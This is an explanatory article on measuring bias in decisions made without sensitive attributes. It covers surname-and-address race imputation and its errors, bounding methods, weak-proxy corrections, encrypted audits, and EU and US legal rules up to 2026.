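Without gender records, the company sees only the "Everyone" column, which shows that it selected 40% of applicants and rejected 40% of the able ones. In case 1, both rates were 40% for women and for men. In case 2, the panel selected 25% of women and 55% of men, and rejected 60% of able women and 20% of able men. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls the 30-point difference in selection rates demographic disparity, and the 40-point difference among able applicants true positive rate disparity. The company can't calculate either disparity from the totals.

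The company couldn't tell from gender records alone whether the gap in case 2 came from leakage or from bias that blinding can't remove. It would also need results from panels that saw the names.

### A blind judge and an informed auditor

Keeping the attribute from the judge doesn't require keeping it from everyone. The insurer could split the work like this:

1. Applicants state their gender and origin on a separate form that carries only a number.
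2. The panel gets the redacted files, with the same numbers, and makes its decisions.
3. An auditor then matches the decisions to the forms and reports totals for each group.

Other blind decisions can be audited too. The health-risk software never received patients' race, but the hospital had recorded it, and researchers used those records to find the bias. California's prosecutors make their first decision blind, but a county can still use the full file to compare charging rates by race.

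### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Many organisations have no such form. US law prohibits credit card and car-loan companies from discriminating by race but also generally bars them from asking applicants their race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Lenders and regulators therefore use imputation, which means estimating unrecorded attributes from other data.

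The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname gives odds of 40 to 60 that the applicant is Black. The address triples those odds to 120 to 60, or a probability of 67%. This calculation assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

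An auditor can use such probabilities in two ways. The threshold method assigns people to a group if their probability is above a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who doesn't clear it for any group. The weighted method splits each person across groups by probability, so the applicant above adds 0.67 to the count of Black applicants and 0.33 to the count of other applicants.

Both can go badly wrong. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two lenders below come from their example, and the third reverses the second's preference.

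| Lender | True gap in approvals (A minus B) | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Prefers the rich area, but favours B by 10 points within each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Prefers the rich area, and favours A by 10 points within each area | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

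The threshold method labels everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B, so it measures the gap between the neighbourhoods rather than between the groups. The weighted method measures the gap between the groups exactly if the lender treats neighbours from both groups alike. But it understates the gap if the lender favours people in A over their neighbours in B, which is the behaviour an auditor most wants to catch.

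Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the applicants' race was known. They inferred race from location alone because the public data leave out surnames. The weighted method understated the racial gaps in approval, while the threshold method overstated them. The overstatement arose because the threshold method counted mainly Black applicants in mostly Black areas, who were approved less often than Black applicants elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants the method couldn't classify from 6.5% to 63%.

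These errors have had practical consequences. Surname and address estimates supported a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company, and critics cited studies in which the method had exaggerated gaps.

Imputation can also hide part of a gap, because wrong guesses that are unrelated to the decision mix the groups together. In case 2 above, suppose 20% of the people labelled as women are men, and 20% of those labelled as men are women. The selection rates would appear to be 31% and 49%, so the 30-point gap would look like an 18-point gap.

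In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Zhu, Yao and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a data set about American defendants, and guessed race from surnames. By one measure, the gap between racial groups appeared to be 0.02 when it was more than 0.10. The guesses also made the more biased type of model look fairer, so a developer who relied on them could have chosen it.

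### Setting limits on the true gap

An auditor who knows the race of even a few people can measure bias better. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) combine estimated probabilities of each person's race with true records for a small subset, and calculate lower and upper limits on the disparity instead of a single figure.

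Suppose a lender approves 57% of applicants in a neighbourhood where 70% are from group A, and 49% in a neighbourhood where 30% are. The weighted method estimates a gap of 3.2 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. The other calculation fits a line through the two neighbourhoods' approval rates. Approvals rise by 8 points as group A's share goes from 30% to 70%, so they would rise by 20 points as it goes from 0% to 100%, which gives an estimated gap of 20 points.

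The true gap lies between 3.2 and 20 points if A does better than B within a neighbourhood and, within each group, people in the mostly-A neighbourhood do better than people in the other one. If both patterns are reversed, the two figures swap roles as upper and lower limits. If only one is reversed, the true gap may fall outside the limits. The auditor uses the small subset to check these patterns, so the subset has to resemble the rest of the population.

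In tests on voter records and COMPAS, these limits were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. They can still be wide when the guesses are poor, as with the range from 3.2 to 20.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect taxpayers' race. Academic and government researchers imputed it, and matched some taxpayers to voter registrations that state it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others. This disparity existed even though IRS staff had no record of race, and nobody could have found it from the agency's own files alone.

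### The case for weak guesses

Zhu and colleagues would have auditors use poor guesses about people's race and correct for the errors, because an accurate guess exposes something a person may have chosen not to disclose. If the auditor knows that 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, an apparent 18-point gap is 60% of the true one, so dividing by 0.6 gives the true gap of 30 points.

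The error rates are hard to learn without knowing anyone's true group. Zhu and colleagues estimate them by comparing the answers of three separate guessers. If all three are often right, they will agree more often than they would by chance, and how often they agree and disagree can be used to work out how often each one is wrong. The method estimates these rates separately for each possible decision, so it allows for guessers that are worse at identifying people who were turned down. On COMPAS, it worked with guesses that were only about 69% accurate.

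Each guesser has to give some information about the group, and their errors have to be independent once the true group is known. That independence is doubtful. A family that has kept a traditional surname may also be more likely to choose a traditional first name and live near relatives, so guesses based on surname, first name and address will tend to be right or wrong together. The correction would then treat shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

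The privacy benefit is also smaller than it looks, because whoever runs the audit holds all the guesses about a person and can combine them. With two equally large groups and three independent guessers that are each 70% accurate, a person whom all three place in the same group has about a 93% chance of belonging to it.

### Audits on encrypted records

Cryptography makes it possible to use true answers without letting anyone read them. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice: Fairness with Encrypted Sensitive Attributes*, split each person's answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer on its own. One goes to the company and the other to a regulator.

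Suppose we want to count the women a company selected. Each applicant codes their gender as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, sends the regulator a random number, and sends the company the code minus that number. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 1 − 37 = −36 becomes 64.

| Selected applicant | Code | Regulator's number | Company's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryam Haddad | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second applicant | 0 | 82 | 18 |
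| Third applicant | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, last two digits | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Adding 24 and 78 gives 102, or 2 after dropping the first digit, so the company selected two women. The regulator's 37 and the company's 64 would each have been just as likely if Haddad were a man.

The real protocol uses much larger numbers. It can also certify that a model meets a fairness standard without showing the regulator how the model works, or train a model to meet the standard. Someone who receives a decision can ask the regulator to check that it came from the certified model, in case the company has switched to another. The model never uses the sensitive attribute to make decisions.

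All this depends on the company and the regulator not pooling their numbers, and on applicants answering truthfully. The basic version also lets one side read the other features, which may reveal the attribute anyway. Kilbertus and colleagues can hide those too with about twice the computation, but then the company can't explore its own data to build a better model.

Elzayn and colleagues describe a related arrangement in the system Meta uses to balance its ad audiences. Meta adds random noise to its estimates of users' race to protect individuals. It also prompts some users to state their race in a survey that another company, YouGov, conducts outside Facebook. Secure computation protects the answers, so Meta can measure a gap without holding a readable list of users and their races. The survey supplies true answers for a small group and the estimates cover everybody else, and the method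 of upper and lower limits requires both. But people who answer may differ from those who ignore the prompt, and encryption doesn't correct for that difference.

### What the law permits and requires

European data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other characteristics. Gender and age are not on the list, so auditing for gender or age bias is legally easier.

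Estimating the missing information doesn't avoid this prohibition. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that a guess about someone's ethnicity counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong. A surname or postcode can count too when an organisation uses it to make the guess.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They must meet strict conditions:

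- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use, replaces names with pseudonyms, and controls and documents access.
- No other party gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

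The European Commission wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data protection authorities had asked for this in January, the National Law Review reports. It isn't obvious how the ban on access by other parties applies to outside auditors, or to a regulator that holds half of an encrypted answer.

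Article 4a permits audits but expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Developers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028. Article 4a also covers only AI, so an employer whose blind judges are people needs another legal basis, such as applicants' explicit consent.

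In the United States, the rules depend on the type of loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* lets lenders ask for most information but restricts questions about race, religion, national origin and sex, though lenders may ask them to test their own compliance. For mortgages, the law generally requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*. If applicants refuse to answer, the CFPB tells the lender to note these details as far as possible from appearance or surname. That is why Chen and colleagues could check their methods on mortgages but not on car loans.

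The federal government has withdrawn much of the legal reason to look for gaps between groups. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation, effective 21 July, and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had been there since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

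Mortgage lenders still have to collect the data, and treating applicants differently because of race is still illegal. But a lender with a blind model now has less to fear from federal regulators if the model produces an unjustified gap, so it has less reason to check for one.

The change may not last. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Some states are also strengthening their own protections. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which lenders have challenged in court, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

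New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category and divides it by the highest rate. In case 2 above, women's ratio would be 25/55, or 0.45. The employer has to publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors leave out people whose category is unknown, so the published figures can mislead if many applicants decline to answer.

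### Objections to keeping records

People have good reasons to withhold this information. Kilbertus and colleagues note that a company could use it against them, and that sharing it more widely increases what a data breach can expose. In a small firm, a curious manager with access to the forms could quickly undo the blinding by reading them.

Defenders of audits reply that refusing to keep records protects people less than it seems to. An employer who wants to discriminate by ethnicity can make a fair guess from a surname and an address, but an honest employer without records can't check its own decisions for bias. This reply is good for ethnicity and gender, which names often reveal, but much weaker for religion, sexual orientation or a hidden disability, where a record may expose something colleagues would never have guessed. For these attributes, voluntary answers and encryption seem worth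 the extra trouble, even if they make the audit less complete.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a report states that the panel rejected every Indigenous applicant and there was only one, readers know that person was rejected. Auditors can withhold figures for very small groups, but then those groups go unchecked.

Some people object to classifying people by race at all. A form may have no box that fits someone with parents from two groups, and imputation assigns people a race without asking them. The best measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor testing whether a panel reacts to the group an applicant seems to belong to needs the race the panel would perceive, which may differ from the applicant's own answer. People's own answers are better for finding out which communities are losing out overall.

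Lenders in the New Jersey case argue that liability for gaps pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. That can happen if the only way to close a gap is to set different cut-offs for different races. But an audit can reveal a flaw that developers can correct without using race, such as the label bias in the health-risk software.

### Other uses for the attribute

Sometimes an organisation needs to know a sensitive attribute to treat a person properly, rather than to audit its decisions. A candidate with dyslexia may need extra time in a written test, and a blind candidate may need a version that works with a screen reader. The person arranging the test has to know about the disability, but they usually don't need to tell the person marking it.

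The judge may need the attribute if the same fact means opposite things in different groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that hiding the group can then hurt everybody. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 60% chance of repaying. In group A, 70% of people who have recently moved house repay and 30% of the others do, while in group B the figures are reversed. A bank that sees the group lends to half of the applicants. If the groups are equally large, a blind bank estimates a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and lends to nobody.

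Real cases are rarely this extreme, but blinding can have unexpected effects on prices too. *Protecting the Protected Group* notes that the gap between men's and women's insurance premiums eventually grew after a European initiative to stop insurers from using gender. Detecting that change required records of customers' gender.

Test designers use group records to find questions that measure different things in different groups. They compare men and women who have the same score on the rest of the test. Suppose the insurer's test for claims analysts includes a question about a damaged cricket pavilion, and 80% of the men in this comparison answer it correctly but only 55% of the women do. The question probably measures knowledge of cricket as well as claims work. The insurer can replace it with one about a damaged kitchen without telling the people who mark the test which candidates are women.
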